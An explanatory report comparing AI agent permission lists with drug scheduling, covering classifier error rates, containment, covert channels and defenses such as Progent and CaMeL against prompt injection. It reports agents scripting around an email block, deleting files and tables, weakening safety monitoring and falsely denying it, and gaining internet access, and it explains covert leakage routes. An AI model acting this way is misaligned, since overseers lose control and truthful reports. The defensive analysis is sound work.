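At its published rates of 0.4 percent false blocks and 17 percent misses, auto mode would block about 40 of the same company's safe calls and miss about 1.7 dangerous ones each day. Compared with the 95 percent check, that is 460 fewer false blocks and 1.2 more misses. Auto mode is the better choice only if one missed dangerous call does less harm than about 380 false blocks.

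If a false block costs $1, the stricter check is justified only when a missed danger costs more than about $380. That includes a harmful payment that loses $10,000, but not a mistaken meeting change that costs $20 to fix. This is a practical reason to set a different threshold for each tier.

False blocks can be more disruptive when nobody is watching. If auto mode blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, it prompts a person for a decision. In a scheduled run, that request waits until someone opens the session, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 400 safe calls if the false-block rate were 5 percent, or after about 5,000 if it were 0.4 percent.

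### When users switch the checks off

These calculations assume that people leave the check on. Anthropic reports that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Many users have written rules that let the agent run any Python program without asking, which permits almost anything. Approval fatigue probably explains some of this. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

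Over-classification can therefore lead to the same harm as under-classification. Suppose the 95 percent check annoys people so much that a quarter of the calls, including a quarter of the dangerous ones, run with no check:

dangerous calls missed = (7.5 × 5%) + 2.5 ≈ 2.9 a day

That is almost six times as many as when everyone used the check, and more than the 1.7 a day that the looser check would miss if everyone kept it on. With these figures, the stricter check becomes more dangerous than the looser one once people turn it off for about 13 percent of calls. A builder comparing two checks should count the calls that bypass each one as well as the errors on the calls it examines.

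### Signs of each error

An auditor can find false blocks by reading a sample of stopped calls. In the example with the 95 percent check, about 98 out of 100 would be safe. Missed dangers are much harder to find this way, because only about one allowed call in 19,000 is dangerous. An auditor would have to review about 57,000 allowed calls, or six days' worth, to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. It is more practical to insert fake dangerous calls, as a company might do to test its human reviewers, and to look for indirect signs:

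| Possible error | Sign | What to check for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tier too lenient | Two actions with the same effect are in different tiers | Whether it can delete a database record by editing a file |
| Tier too lenient | Use of a mild action jumps after a similar one becomes stricter | Whether it shares more files after external email starts to need approval |
| Tier too lenient | An action does more than its name or the request suggests | What changed in a test copy of the company's files after each script ran |
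| Tier too strict | Ordinary tasks fail for lack of a permission | Which jobs employees finish by hand after the agent gives up |
| Tier too strict | People bypass the check or write very broad exceptions | Who has turned off prompts, and what they were doing at the time |
| Tier too strict | An action has no safety record because nobody may try it | Whether anyone has tested it on invented data |

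The third sign can appear even when the agent does exactly what the user asked. In one case from *Shall We Approve?*, a user asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular program. Auto mode allowed the program to run, and it also replaced the project's source code with a comment. In another case, a command to update a database deleted three of its tables. Nothing in either request indicated the damage, but comparing the files before and after a trial run revealed it.

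An auditor can look for tiers that are too strict by writing realistic tasks without consulting the permission list, then checking which ones the list would block. The first version of Noyan's test requests included 46 that needed a permission the employee's department didn't have. Most described plausible work that the department limits didn't provide for, such as reading email from outside the company. He then revised the limits and the company's written policy and generated new requests, which produced only three conflicts.

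Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which might mean that the prompts cover too many harmless actions. It might also reflect careless review, since Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of the clearly dangerous commands. To distinguish between these explanations, an auditor can have someone who isn't in a hurry recheck a sample of the approved calls, along with some fake dangerous ones.

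## Revising the list

An auditor who finds an item in the wrong tier has to get someone to move it. Drug law provides several ways to move a drug between schedules, but the US government has been arguing about marijuana's schedule for decades. An agent's permission list needs revising much more often than a drug schedule, because builders keep replacing the agent's model.

### Four routes for moving a drug

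Any interested party can petition to change a drug's schedule, and the DEA can also start a review itself or at the request of HHS. Both routes lead to the HHS evaluation and formal rulemaking described earlier. Lawrence and Pozen think Congress wanted this process to keep officials open to new evidence. But they report that the DEA has only granted rescheduling petitions submitted by drug companies. They presumably mean petitions for looser controls, since the process that moved hydrocodone combinations to Schedule II also began with a petition.

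The third route is a treaty. If an international drug treaty requires the United States to control a substance, the Attorney General can schedule it without the usual findings or procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). The fourth is an act of Congress. Only Congress can move a drug and change what a schedule requires at the same time, which the DEA has asked it to do for xylazine.

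### Marijuana's case

Marijuana has been through all four routes. The main dates up to April 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service, Lawrence and Pozen, and the *Timeline of Federal Marijuana Rescheduling 2022-2026* (2026) from Ohio State University's Drug Enforcement and Policy Center.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Congress puts marijuana in Schedule I |
| December 1989 | The DEA denies a petition to move it |
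| October 2022 | President Biden asks HHS and the DEA to review its schedule |
| August 2023 | HHS recommends Schedule III |
| May 2024 | The Justice Department proposes a rule to move it there |
| January 2025 | A DEA judge cancels the hearing eight days before it is due to start |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders the Attorney General to speed up the process |
| April 2026 | The Justice Department moves some medical marijuana to Schedule III |
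| June 2026 | A new hearing opens on moving the rest |
| September 2026 | The judge pauses the case |
| November 2026 | The parties file their final briefs |

A dispute over who should take part stopped the first hearing. The DEA had chosen 25 participants. Two of them, Hemp for Victory and Village Farms, accused it of favoring opponents of the change and of having improper private contact with them. They asked the judge to remove the DEA as the rule's official proponent. He refused, but he let them appeal to the head of the DEA and canceled the hearing in the meantime. The DEA controlled the timetable for that appeal, and almost a year later it had not set a schedule for written arguments, Marijuana Moment reported.

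In April 2026 the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, used the treaty route to avoid this delay. His order took effect immediately, but it covered only marijuana in FDA-approved products or under a state medical license (Justice Department, 2026). In May two groups opposed to the change asked a federal appeals court to set the order aside (Smart Approaches to Marijuana, *Petition for Review*, 2026).

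The hearing on the broader proposal began on June 29, according to Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026), and ended on July 15. This time the DEA argued firmly for the change. "Marijuana can no longer remain in Schedule I", it wrote in an August brief, while seven other parties argued for keeping it there (Cannabis Business Times' *DEA Makes Final Schedule III Case* (2026)).

Three of the opponents then asked the judge for a pause because of the GAO audit of drug scheduling, and he agreed on September 29. In October he declined to reopen the hearing for testimony about the audit but allowed more briefs (NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026)). The parties had filed them by November 6 (Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026)). News reports showed no ruling by early December. The judge's ruling will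 only be a recommendation to the head of the DEA, who makes the decision (Cogent Law's *Cannabis Rescheduling Reaches Its Final Stage* (2026)).

### A schedule that depends on the license

Since the April order, marijuana's schedule has depended partly on who handles it. A gram under a state medical license is in Schedule III, while an identical gram from an unlicensed grower is in Schedule I. The order therefore combines the Controlled Substances Act's two lists, one of substances and one of people allowed to handle them.

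A state license doesn't make a business fully legal under federal law. Businesses must also register with the DEA, although those that applied within 60 days could keep operating while they waited for a decision. Marijuana is still not an FDA-approved medicine, so even a registered seller may be breaking a separate law on unapproved drugs. Recreational sales remain a federal crime, even in the 24 states that have removed some of their own penalties.

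This approach lets regulators relax the rules for supervised businesses without relaxing them for everyone. But it also gives states some control over a federal schedule. If a state licenses more growers, more marijuana moves to Schedule III without any new federal finding about its risks.

An agent builder could similarly let the finance team's agent make small payments without approval but require approval for the same payments from any other agent. The builder would then have to control who can add agents to the finance group, since anyone who can do that can loosen payment controls without changing the permission list.

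### Why revision stalls

The burden of proof is one obstacle, because Schedule I restricts the research that could justify moving a drug to a lower schedule. Gillespie and Oliva, in *Institutional Design, Drug Policy, and the Limits of Abstraction* (2026), describe a related problem with what counts as evidence of abuse. When people take a drug on their own initiative instead of on medical advice, the DEA treats that as a sign of abuse potential. But outside research, nobody can lawfully take a Schedule I drug on medical advice, so almost all use of it counts as evidence for keeping it in Schedule I.

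Gillespie and Oliva add that drugs move to stricter schedules much more often than to looser ones. For example, the DEA moved buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, from Schedule V to Schedule III in 2002. Fenfluramine, which the DEA removed from Schedule IV in 2022, is a rare exception. The imbalance alone doesn't prove bias, because some harms become clear only after millions of people have taken a drug, as happened with hydrocodone. The circular definition of abuse is a stronger argument for bias, since it would keep a drug in Schedule I even if the drug were fairly safe.

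An agent's log can lead to the same circular reasoning. Suppose a builder blocks the office agent from sharing files and counts each blocked attempt as a sign that the agent is dangerous. The agent will then look more dangerous every time an employee asks it to share an ordinary file. Someone has to check what each blocked call would have done before counting it.

Treaties limit how far a country can loosen its controls on a drug. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 requires the United States to restrict marijuana to medical and scientific purposes. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2024 that Schedule III would satisfy most of the treaty's requirements, but Blanche still had to add import and export permits. The treaty also requires the government to buy the whole harvest, so under the order the government buys licensed marijuana at a nominal price and sells it back. The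 treaty helped Blanche reschedule medical marijuana quickly, but it would be an obstacle to a lawful market for recreational marijuana.

People also build businesses and careers around a drug's current legal status. In 2018 Congress legalized hemp, a form of cannabis with very little of one type of THC, and accidentally opened a national market for intoxicating drinks and gummies made from it. Lawrence and Pozen recount how the new hemp industry fought for years to keep the loophole. Congress didn't change the definition of hemp until November 2025, and it gave the industry a year before the change took effect.

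Strict schedules also give some groups a financial stake in whether the schedules change. The DEA both schedules drugs and enforces the criminal law on them, so Lawrence and Pozen argue that it has a budgetary reason to keep controls strict. Marijuana businesses, by contrast, could save a lot of money if marijuana moved to Schedule III, because federal tax law denies ordinary business deductions to companies that sell drugs in Schedules I and II.

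Finally, the sides disagree about who should decide. According to Hasse, all the outside participants the DEA admitted to the 2026 hearing opposed the change. The reform group NORML said the DEA had excluded it and other advocates (*Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings*, 2026). Opponents complained too, because a DEA lawyer argued that they couldn't use the hearing to challenge HHS's new test for medical use (Law360, *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*). If the judge agrees with the lawyer, the courts will probably have to settle the most disputed part of the case.

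### Should the system itself change?

Lawrence and Pozen want to keep the schedules but change who assigns drugs to them, what evidence counts, and which schedules are available. They would move scheduling decisions from the DEA to a senior official who answers directly to the president, preferably the head of a health agency. The Attorney General could take the power back from the DEA without a new law.

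Lawrence and Pozen would also let officials consider a drug's social and recreational benefits and the drawbacks of banning it, neither of which counts under current law. In 2024 the judge in the marijuana case rejected patients as witnesses because they had no academic training in the subject. Lawrence and Pozen suggest hearing from more of the people a decision affects, perhaps through panels of randomly chosen citizens.

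Their two new schedules would allow non-medical use under controls:

| | Schedule A | Schedule B |
|---|---|---|
| Likely example | Heroin | Marijuana |
| Who could supply it | Nonprofit or government programs, such as supervised injection sites | Registered businesses |
| Main controls | Supervision, dose limits, secure storage | Limits on advertising, potency and lobbying |

A drug could be in both one of these schedules and a medical schedule, so fentanyl could be available in hospitals and in supervised programs. Officials could also move drugs between A and B. Lawrence and Pozen hope this would give marijuana companies a reason not to encourage heavy use, because if their product caused enough harm, officials could move it to Schedule A, where companies couldn't sell it for profit. The threat would work only if officials were willing to close a large legal industry, and the hemp case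 suggests that would be difficult.

Gillespie and Oliva agree that the DEA should not control scheduling, but they have more faith in the FDA. They point out that the FDA already weighs benefits against harms and can use evidence from ordinary medical practice as well as from trials. Lawrence and Pozen answer this kind of proposal by arguing that scientists can measure a drug's risks but can't settle how much its pleasures or the harms of a ban should count. They also worry about staff moving between the FDA and drug companies.

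The marijuana case gives some support to Lawrence and Pozen's view that a visible political official should decide. The process started moving when one president asked for a review, stalled inside the DEA, and moved again after another president intervened. But if a political official decided, a drug's schedule could change after every election. Lawrence and Pozen mostly welcome this because the present system changes so little, though they would protect people who had relied on the old rules.

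Gillespie and Oliva are also wary of adding schedules while the criteria for using them remain so poor. This is a serious objection to adopting Schedules A and B alone, but a weaker one to the full proposal, which would also change the criteria.

### A revision procedure for an agent list

An agent builder can avoid many of these problems by deciding in advance what will trigger a review:

| Trigger | What to review | When |
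|---|---|---|
| An incident or near miss | The action involved and any other action with the same effect | The same day |
| A new tool | The tool and the existing tools it could be combined with | Before the agent can use it |
| A new model | Every entry on the list | Before the switch |
| An expiry date | The permission that is about to expire | A week or two ahead |

Expiry dates put the burden on whoever wants to keep a permission. If nobody renews the office agent's access to payroll, the access ends. Emergency restrictions should instead stay in place until someone lifts them, but a named person should have to confirm or lift them within, say, two weeks. If they expired automatically, a dangerous action could become available again because someone missed a meeting, much as the DEA's temporary order on the designer benzodiazepines nearly lapsed. Without a deadline for that decision, they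 could last for years without anyone defending them.

Any engineer on duty should be able to tighten the list by blocking an action immediately, and should then write down the reason and tell the people affected. The engineer should also block other routes to the same result, because an agent that can't use the delete tool may try to delete with a script.

Loosening a restriction should require a second person's approval. The employee who wants the permission has a reason to underestimate the danger, and a security engineer who gets blamed for accidents but not for delays has a reason to refuse. The decision should go to someone responsible for both accidents and delays, such as the head of the department whose money and work are at stake. For the same reason, the engineer who imposed an emergency restriction shouldn't be the only person who can lift it.

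Before loosening a control for good, the builder can run a trial. The agent proposes each action as usual, a person still approves it, and the software records whether the action would have been correct without the approval. The length of the trial matters. If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent attempts, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about

3 ÷ *n*

with 95 percent confidence. A hundred clean payments therefore can't rule out an error rate of 3 percent. A trial will reveal common mistakes, but the builder will still need spending limits to contain rare ones.

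### Why a new model reopens every entry

Replacing an AI agent's model can make its safety record irrelevant, even if its tools and permissions stay the same. Oxycodone's safety record remains relevant to new batches because the molecule doesn't change, although the drug's effects vary with the person, the dose and the setting.

A better model can make the same permission safer or more dangerous. It may misread fewer invoices, but it may also be better at getting around a block, or able to do things with the same command line that its predecessor couldn't. For example, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A new checking model can also have mixed effects. A more capable checker in Claude Code missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked more safe ones.

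When the model changes, the builder doesn't have to repeat all the earlier work. Whether someone can reverse a bank transfer depends on the bank, so the payment tool's score for "hard to undo" should stay the same. The builder does have to remeasure how likely the agent is to pay the wrong supplier. Open-ended tools such as "run code" need a fuller review, because a new model may change both how likely harm is and how bad it could get.

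Saved approvals should expire when the model changes, because an employee who clicked "don't ask again" made that choice after watching the old model. The builder should also record the exact model version with every call and, if the supplier allows it, prevent automatic updates. Otherwise the agent's behavior could change without triggering a review.

### A worked revision of the office agent

Suppose the company wants to give the office agent a new model. The agent can currently pay known suppliers up to $1,000 per invoice without approval. The finance team asks to raise the limit to $3,000 because the new model is supposed to be more accurate.

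The old model made one harmful payment in 2,000. Engineers run the new one on 3,000 test invoices, and it makes no mistakes. By the formula above, the new model's error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so the test does not show that it is an improvement. The company uses that cautious figure to decide whether approval is worth its cost.

As before, asking a manager costs $1, and the manager catches two thirds of harmful payments. If a wrong payment loses the full amount, the most that approval can save on a $1,000 payment is

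1/1,000 × 2/3 × $1,000 = $0.67

That is less than the cost of asking, so the existing limit can stay. For a $3,000 payment, the figure is

1/1,000 × 2/3 × $3,000 = $2.00

Approval could save twice what it costs, so the head of finance turns down the higher limit for now and starts a trial. If the agent handles another 3,000 invoices without a mistake, the cautious error rate falls to 1 in 2,000, and the possible saving from approving a $3,000 payment falls to $1.00, which is what approval costs. At 40 payments a day, the trial would take 75 working days. Someone must also check the payments against suppliers' statements, because the manager misses a third of the bad payments and so can't confirm that there were none.

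The calculation treats mistakes as independent, but a model that misreads a new invoice format may make the same mistake on every invoice that uses it. With 40 payments a day, raising the limit to $3,000 per payment would raise the most the agent could lose in a day from $40,000 to $120,000. The company can prevent that increase by limiting total payments to $40,000 a day, even if it later allows larger single payments.

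The engineers also find a problem with the "run code" permission. The company had let the agent's sandbox connect to the mail server so that a script could send managers a weekly report. In one test, the engineers block the agent from emailing a supplier. The old model had stopped and reported the failure, but the new one writes a script that sends the message through the mail server. An engineer cuts the connection that afternoon.

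This also stops the weekly report. The head of finance has two weeks to decide what to do and, after talking to the managers, approves a separate tool that can send the report only to their addresses. The sandbox stays disconnected. The company records the decisions for these and the other entries before the new model starts work:

| Action | Old setting | Result with the new model | New setting | Next review |
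|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search files | No approval | No new problems | No approval | In a year, or at the next model change |
| Pay a known supplier | Approval above $1,000 | No errors in 3,000 test invoices | Approval above $1,000, with a trial up to $3,000 | After 3,000 more invoices |
| Send external email | Approval every time | Followed some instructions planted in test messages | Approval every time | In six months |
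| Run code | Sandbox connected to the mail server | Used a script to get around an email block | Sandbox with no connection | Before anyone restores a connection |

The engineers save this list with the model's version number. If the new model causes trouble and they have to return to the old one, they can restore the settings they tested with the old model, except for the mail connection, which they now know can bypass the email controls.

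## Judging whether the list contains a general-purpose agent

The engineers have now tested the office agent's revised list and closed the one bypass they found, but containment requires more. An agent is contained if its possible effects stay within a stated bound even when it errs or is misled. For the office agent, the bound might be that no outsider ever receives payroll data and that the company never loses more than $40,000 in a day.

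A permission list can guarantee such a bound only if four premises are true:

1. Coverage: every serious harm requires at least one restricted action.
2. Recognition: the system recognizes that action when the agent attempts it.
3. Control: the control on the action then stops it.
4. Authority: the agent cannot change the list or gain permissions from elsewhere.

If all four hold, the agent can't do serious harm. If they mostly hold, the gaps add up. Suppose 95 percent of possible harms require a restricted action, the system recognizes 95 percent of those, the control stops 95 percent of the ones it recognizes, and the agent has no way around the control in 95 percent of the remaining cases:

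0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 81 percent

The list then prevents about four harms in five, and an attacker who can choose among them will look for the fifth.

### Harm without a restricted action

An agent can do damage using only permitted actions. The office agent might open a contract, misread it, and tell the head of finance that canceling it is free, though opening files and writing answers are both permitted. An attacker could also plant text that leads an agent to prefer one supplier among several acceptable ones. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission system for agents and places both kinds of harm outside its scope.

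Several agents can also cause harm together even when each stays within its permissions. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a test with competing agents in which a monitor missed harm done through an authorized action, although nobody had attacked the system. The paper also cites a proof that approving each action separately doesn't guarantee that the whole system obeys its rules. For example, if two agents each pay the same invoice, neither agent's log contains a mistake. A monitor that sees only one log at a time, and never stops a legitimate payment, has to let both through.

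A builder can respond by restricting how an agent affects the outside world instead of trying to list every harm. *Kairos* (2026) puts an agent's model, tools and memory inside an isolation boundary and makes every outside effect cross a small, fixed set of channels, such as those for files and the network, so any harm to the outside world has to pass a check. This makes the coverage premise much easier to defend, but the argument then depends more on recognition, because nearly everything that crosses the boundary is harmless. The agent's answers to its user also cross the boundary, and nobody can require approval for every sentence.

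### Recognizing a harmful call

The same call can be harmless or harmful. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read email. The agent could use that permission to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links.

The survey goes too far in concluding that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. It compares predicting an agent's behavior to the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no general method can answer. But a real agent usually has a limit on its number of turns, and a builder can estimate error rates from tests. A permission check also doesn't have to predict what an agent will do, because it can inspect each call as the agent makes it.

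The harder problem is that the call itself may not contain evidence of harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still send out secrets in a plausible email. Software that records where each piece of data came from can catch some of these emails. It works best when a tool's arguments have a clear meaning, such as a recipient and an amount. Yang and colleagues found that adding clear rules to users' requests where they were missing also helps. But the builder has to know the rules in advance, which is hard when the agent may receive any task.

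### Stopping the call

Once the system recognizes a restricted action, ordinary software can refuse it reliably. Human approval is weaker because tired reviewers miss things, and leaving the decision to the agent's own model is weaker still. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) modeled a common default, in which the agent holds broad credentials and its model decides what it may do with them. That arrangement failed against all four threats in the study: confused deputies, stolen credentials, prompt injection and compromised sub-agents.

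*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested enforcement outside the model by assuming that an attacker had already taken over the model. The researchers inserted the malicious calls directly rather than trying to fool the model into making them. This tests the control premise well because the result depends mainly on the enforcement software and hardly at all on whether the model happens to resist an attack.

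*Kairos* adopts three old requirements for such software. The agent must not be able to tamper with the monitor, every relevant action must pass through it, and the monitor must be small enough for people to check. A company whose agent can edit the monitor's settings fails the first requirement, however good its rules are.

### Gaining authority from elsewhere

An agent may get around a refusal by asking another agent, or by finding a password in a shared file. *Delegation Without Trust* examined four widely used systems for building or connecting agents and found that three had no built-in confinement to prevent this, and the fourth had only some.

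Noyan replies that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however cleverly it reasons. This is a strong argument for withholding credentials, if the agent can't find them elsewhere. His design is still vulnerable because its classifier reads the task description, which an attacker may be able to influence. But he can state the worst case, in which the agent gets every permission its department may hold except the banned combinations, so a company can decide whether to accept that risk.

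*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shrinks permissions as agents pass them on. An agent can give a helper some of its own authority but never more than it has, and revoking a permission also revokes every permission derived from it. The paper tests the system against an adversary that adapts its behavior but stays within its authority. Shrinking permissions can't fully solve that case, so the paper also specifies when a builder needs to monitor the content agents send.

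### Lampson's confinement problem

These questions are older than language models. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes sandboxing an agent as a case of the confinement problem, which Lampson posed in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). In Lampson's problem, a customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. A program that leaks may still do its job perfectly, so the customer would have no sign that anything was wrong.

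Some leaks use obvious routes, such as saving a file or sending a message, but others are harder to see. The program could encode data in the bill for its services, since the program's owner gets a copy. It could also vary its load on the machine, and another program could read the data from the changes in speed. Lampson called routes like this last one, which nobody intended for communication, covert channels.

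Lampson found that a simple rule forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be sufficient. He called the rule impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. Slides from Purdue University summarize Steven Lipner's 1975 reply, which concluded that a system can close the ordinary channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would slow it unreasonably. *Kairos* assumes that its checked channels are the only ones, and Lampson's examples show that this is a strong assumption.

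Lampson's cheaper alternative was to limit how much a channel can carry. Suppose the office agent may answer suppliers only by choosing one of eight standard replies. Each choice carries at most

log₂ 8 = 3 bits

A salary between $0 and $99,999 takes about 17 bits to encode, so the agent would need six replies to leak one through its choices. It could leak the whole payroll in one email if it could write free text.

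*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to incoming influence. If a model reads an untrusted email only to sort it into one of *n* categories, an attacker can affect the result by at most log₂ *n* bits and can't insert any text. Such a limit fits narrow tasks well, but an agent that has to write original letters needs a much higher one.

### Why no procedure can check every permission system

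Lampson asked where information can go. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) addresses the same question for permissions, which bears directly on the authority premise.

Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give another user the right to read it, or by creating a new file. A right "leaks" when a command puts it in a cell that didn't contain it. Many leaks are intentional, and they matter only if a right can eventually reach someone who shouldn't have it.

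Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this question for every system of this kind. Their proof builds a computer out of permissions:

1. Take any program for a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.
2. Represent each square of the tape the machine has used by a row in the table, and the symbol on that square by a right.
3. Use another right to mark the machine's position and its current state.
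4. Write commands that imitate the machine's steps by deleting the old rights and entering the new ones. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another row.
5. Watch for the right that represents the machine's final state.

That right leaks only if the program reaches its final state, so a procedure that could always predict leaks could also predict whether any program will finish, which mathematicians already knew was impossible.

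Under the theorem, a particular permission system may still be safe, and someone may be able to prove it. Harrison and colleagues made this point, and they found restricted systems for which a procedure exists. One kind allows each command to make only a single change, which they considered too simple to be realistic. Another has no commands that create new users or objects. A computer can always determine whether a system of this second kind is safe, but it may take impractically long. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* mentions a different system from 1976 that a computer can check in time proportional to its size. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected two errors in the original paper, but the main theorem stands.

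All this favors small, fixed lists. If three agents each have ten on-or-off permissions, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations, and a computer can search them all. If twenty agents each have fifteen, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to search one by one. If agents can create new agents and give them permissions, the number of combinations may have no limit. The easiest case is a list from which permissions can only be removed, because nobody can gain a permission and no search is needed.

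Even a complete answer would settle only the authority premise, because it would show which agents can ever get permission to send email but not what they will write.

### How Progent performed

Progent is a practical attempt to keep an agent's permissions from growing unnoticed. A language model reads the user's task and writes rules for which tools the agent may use and with which arguments. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and blocks any call they don't cover.

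Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's to-do email says. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's chat account. The agent needs new tools for this, so the model proposes wider rules. A logic solver, a program that checks formulas exactly, compares the old and new rules. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

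*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

meaning that it allows nothing the old one didn't. Anything wider requires approval. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would need permission to send email, and the approver can refuse.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover office work, banking, chat and travel. Attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without Progent and 1.0 percent with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6 percent of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would have had to approve few of them.

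However, the software approved every expansion automatically in these main tests, so the rules could grow whenever the model proposed it. The results therefore show that the model writes good rules, but not that the formal guarantee works. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write.

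Shi and colleagues tried three attacks adapted to Progent, including text meant to influence the policy updates. Even with automatic approval, these attacks succeeded only slightly more often than the ordinary ones.

### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted material. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model plans the work using only the user's request, while a second model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted material and returns it in a restricted form. A separate program runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks security rules before every tool call.

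If an employee asks the office agent to pay this month's invoice from a known supplier, the first model writes the steps before the invoice is opened. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step, but it could still change the amount, so the software needs a rule about which amounts it will accept from an untrusted file.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* later found a much larger drop in task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL with GPT-5.2 resisted every scored attack with its security rules on, but completed only 37.5 percent of tasks without an attack. With the rules off, it completed 66.7 percent and still resisted 239 of 240 attacks. In this test, the rules seem to have caused most of the drop in task completion while adding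 little to the protection that came from separating planning from reading.

The same paper presents a successor called RANDORI, which completed 75 percent of the tasks and resisted 430 of 432 attacks. It tests its plan on artificial data before using the real account, and it can mark selected untrusted data as acceptable. There were only 16 user tasks, so the completion rates have margins of error of about 19 to 27 points. The attacks came from the benchmark's fixed set and were not adapted to either system.

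Other successors address particular weaknesses. CaMeL's rules apply to one step at a time, and *CaMeLoT* adds a logic for rules about how steps relate over time. For the office agent, such a rule might require a backup before any deletion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to groups of agents. Its developers had to document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any results.

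*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for every situation it expects. The average plan grew from about 5 tool calls on AgentDojo to 41. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defense, the system solved 28 percent at the first attempt and 57 percent within five.

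Attacks designed specifically for this system couldn't add steps, but they could mislead the model that reads the screen into choosing a harmful branch already in the plan. Two further defenses, which compared different descriptions of the screen, failed to stop these attacks. A click has no clear meaning by itself, so the recognition premise is especially weak for these agents.

### What the benchmarks leave out

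The developers of *RATION* also ran Progent and CaMeL on the four benchmarks they used for their own system. They were testing competitors, but the comparison covers a wider range of tasks than either system's AgentDojo results:

| Test | Successful attacks, no defense | With Progent | With CaMeL | Tasks completed without attack, no defense | With Progent | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
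| DTap | 38.7% | 31.1% | 28.4% | 80.7% | 77.1% | 68.7% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 68.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 86.0% | 80.9% | 42.5% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.7% | 19.0% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 44.8% |

AgentDyn and DTap are the two harder tests of the four. AgentDyn is probably the closest to general-purpose work, because its tasks are open-ended and the agent has to change its plans as it learns more. In AgentDyn, both defenses stopped nearly all the attacks, but also nearly all the useful work. In DTap, which covers 14 fields and uses attacks written by another AI agent, both let most of the work continue but prevented only about a fifth to a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

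The researchers also tried the attacks tuned to *RATION* on these two systems. With one method, 51.2 percent succeeded against Progent and 47.0 percent against CaMeL, compared with 64.5 percent with no defense. Attacks tuned to Progent or CaMeL might succeed more often.

All these tests measure attacks by outsiders, so they provide little evidence about an agent that causes harm while trying to help. In the test with the missing web page, an agent using Progent still did something unsafe in 58.3 percent of runs. Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent toward another legitimate hotel, and none of the results above measures covert channels. A low attack rate therefore supports the recognition and control premises for one kind of danger, but it is weak evidence for coverage.

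### The incidents of 2026

Companies' own disclosures provide some evidence about the other dangers. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the explanation, the cases count against the authority premise, because the agents could affect the system meant to monitor them.

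*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains why this is hard to prevent through instructions alone. An agent should work out helpful steps for itself but not give itself new authority, and many useful requests are too vague to show the boundary between the two. A builder can avoid relying on the agent's interpretation by putting the monitoring settings where no agent credential gives access to them.

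The authority premise also failed in September, when an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It now trains them without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

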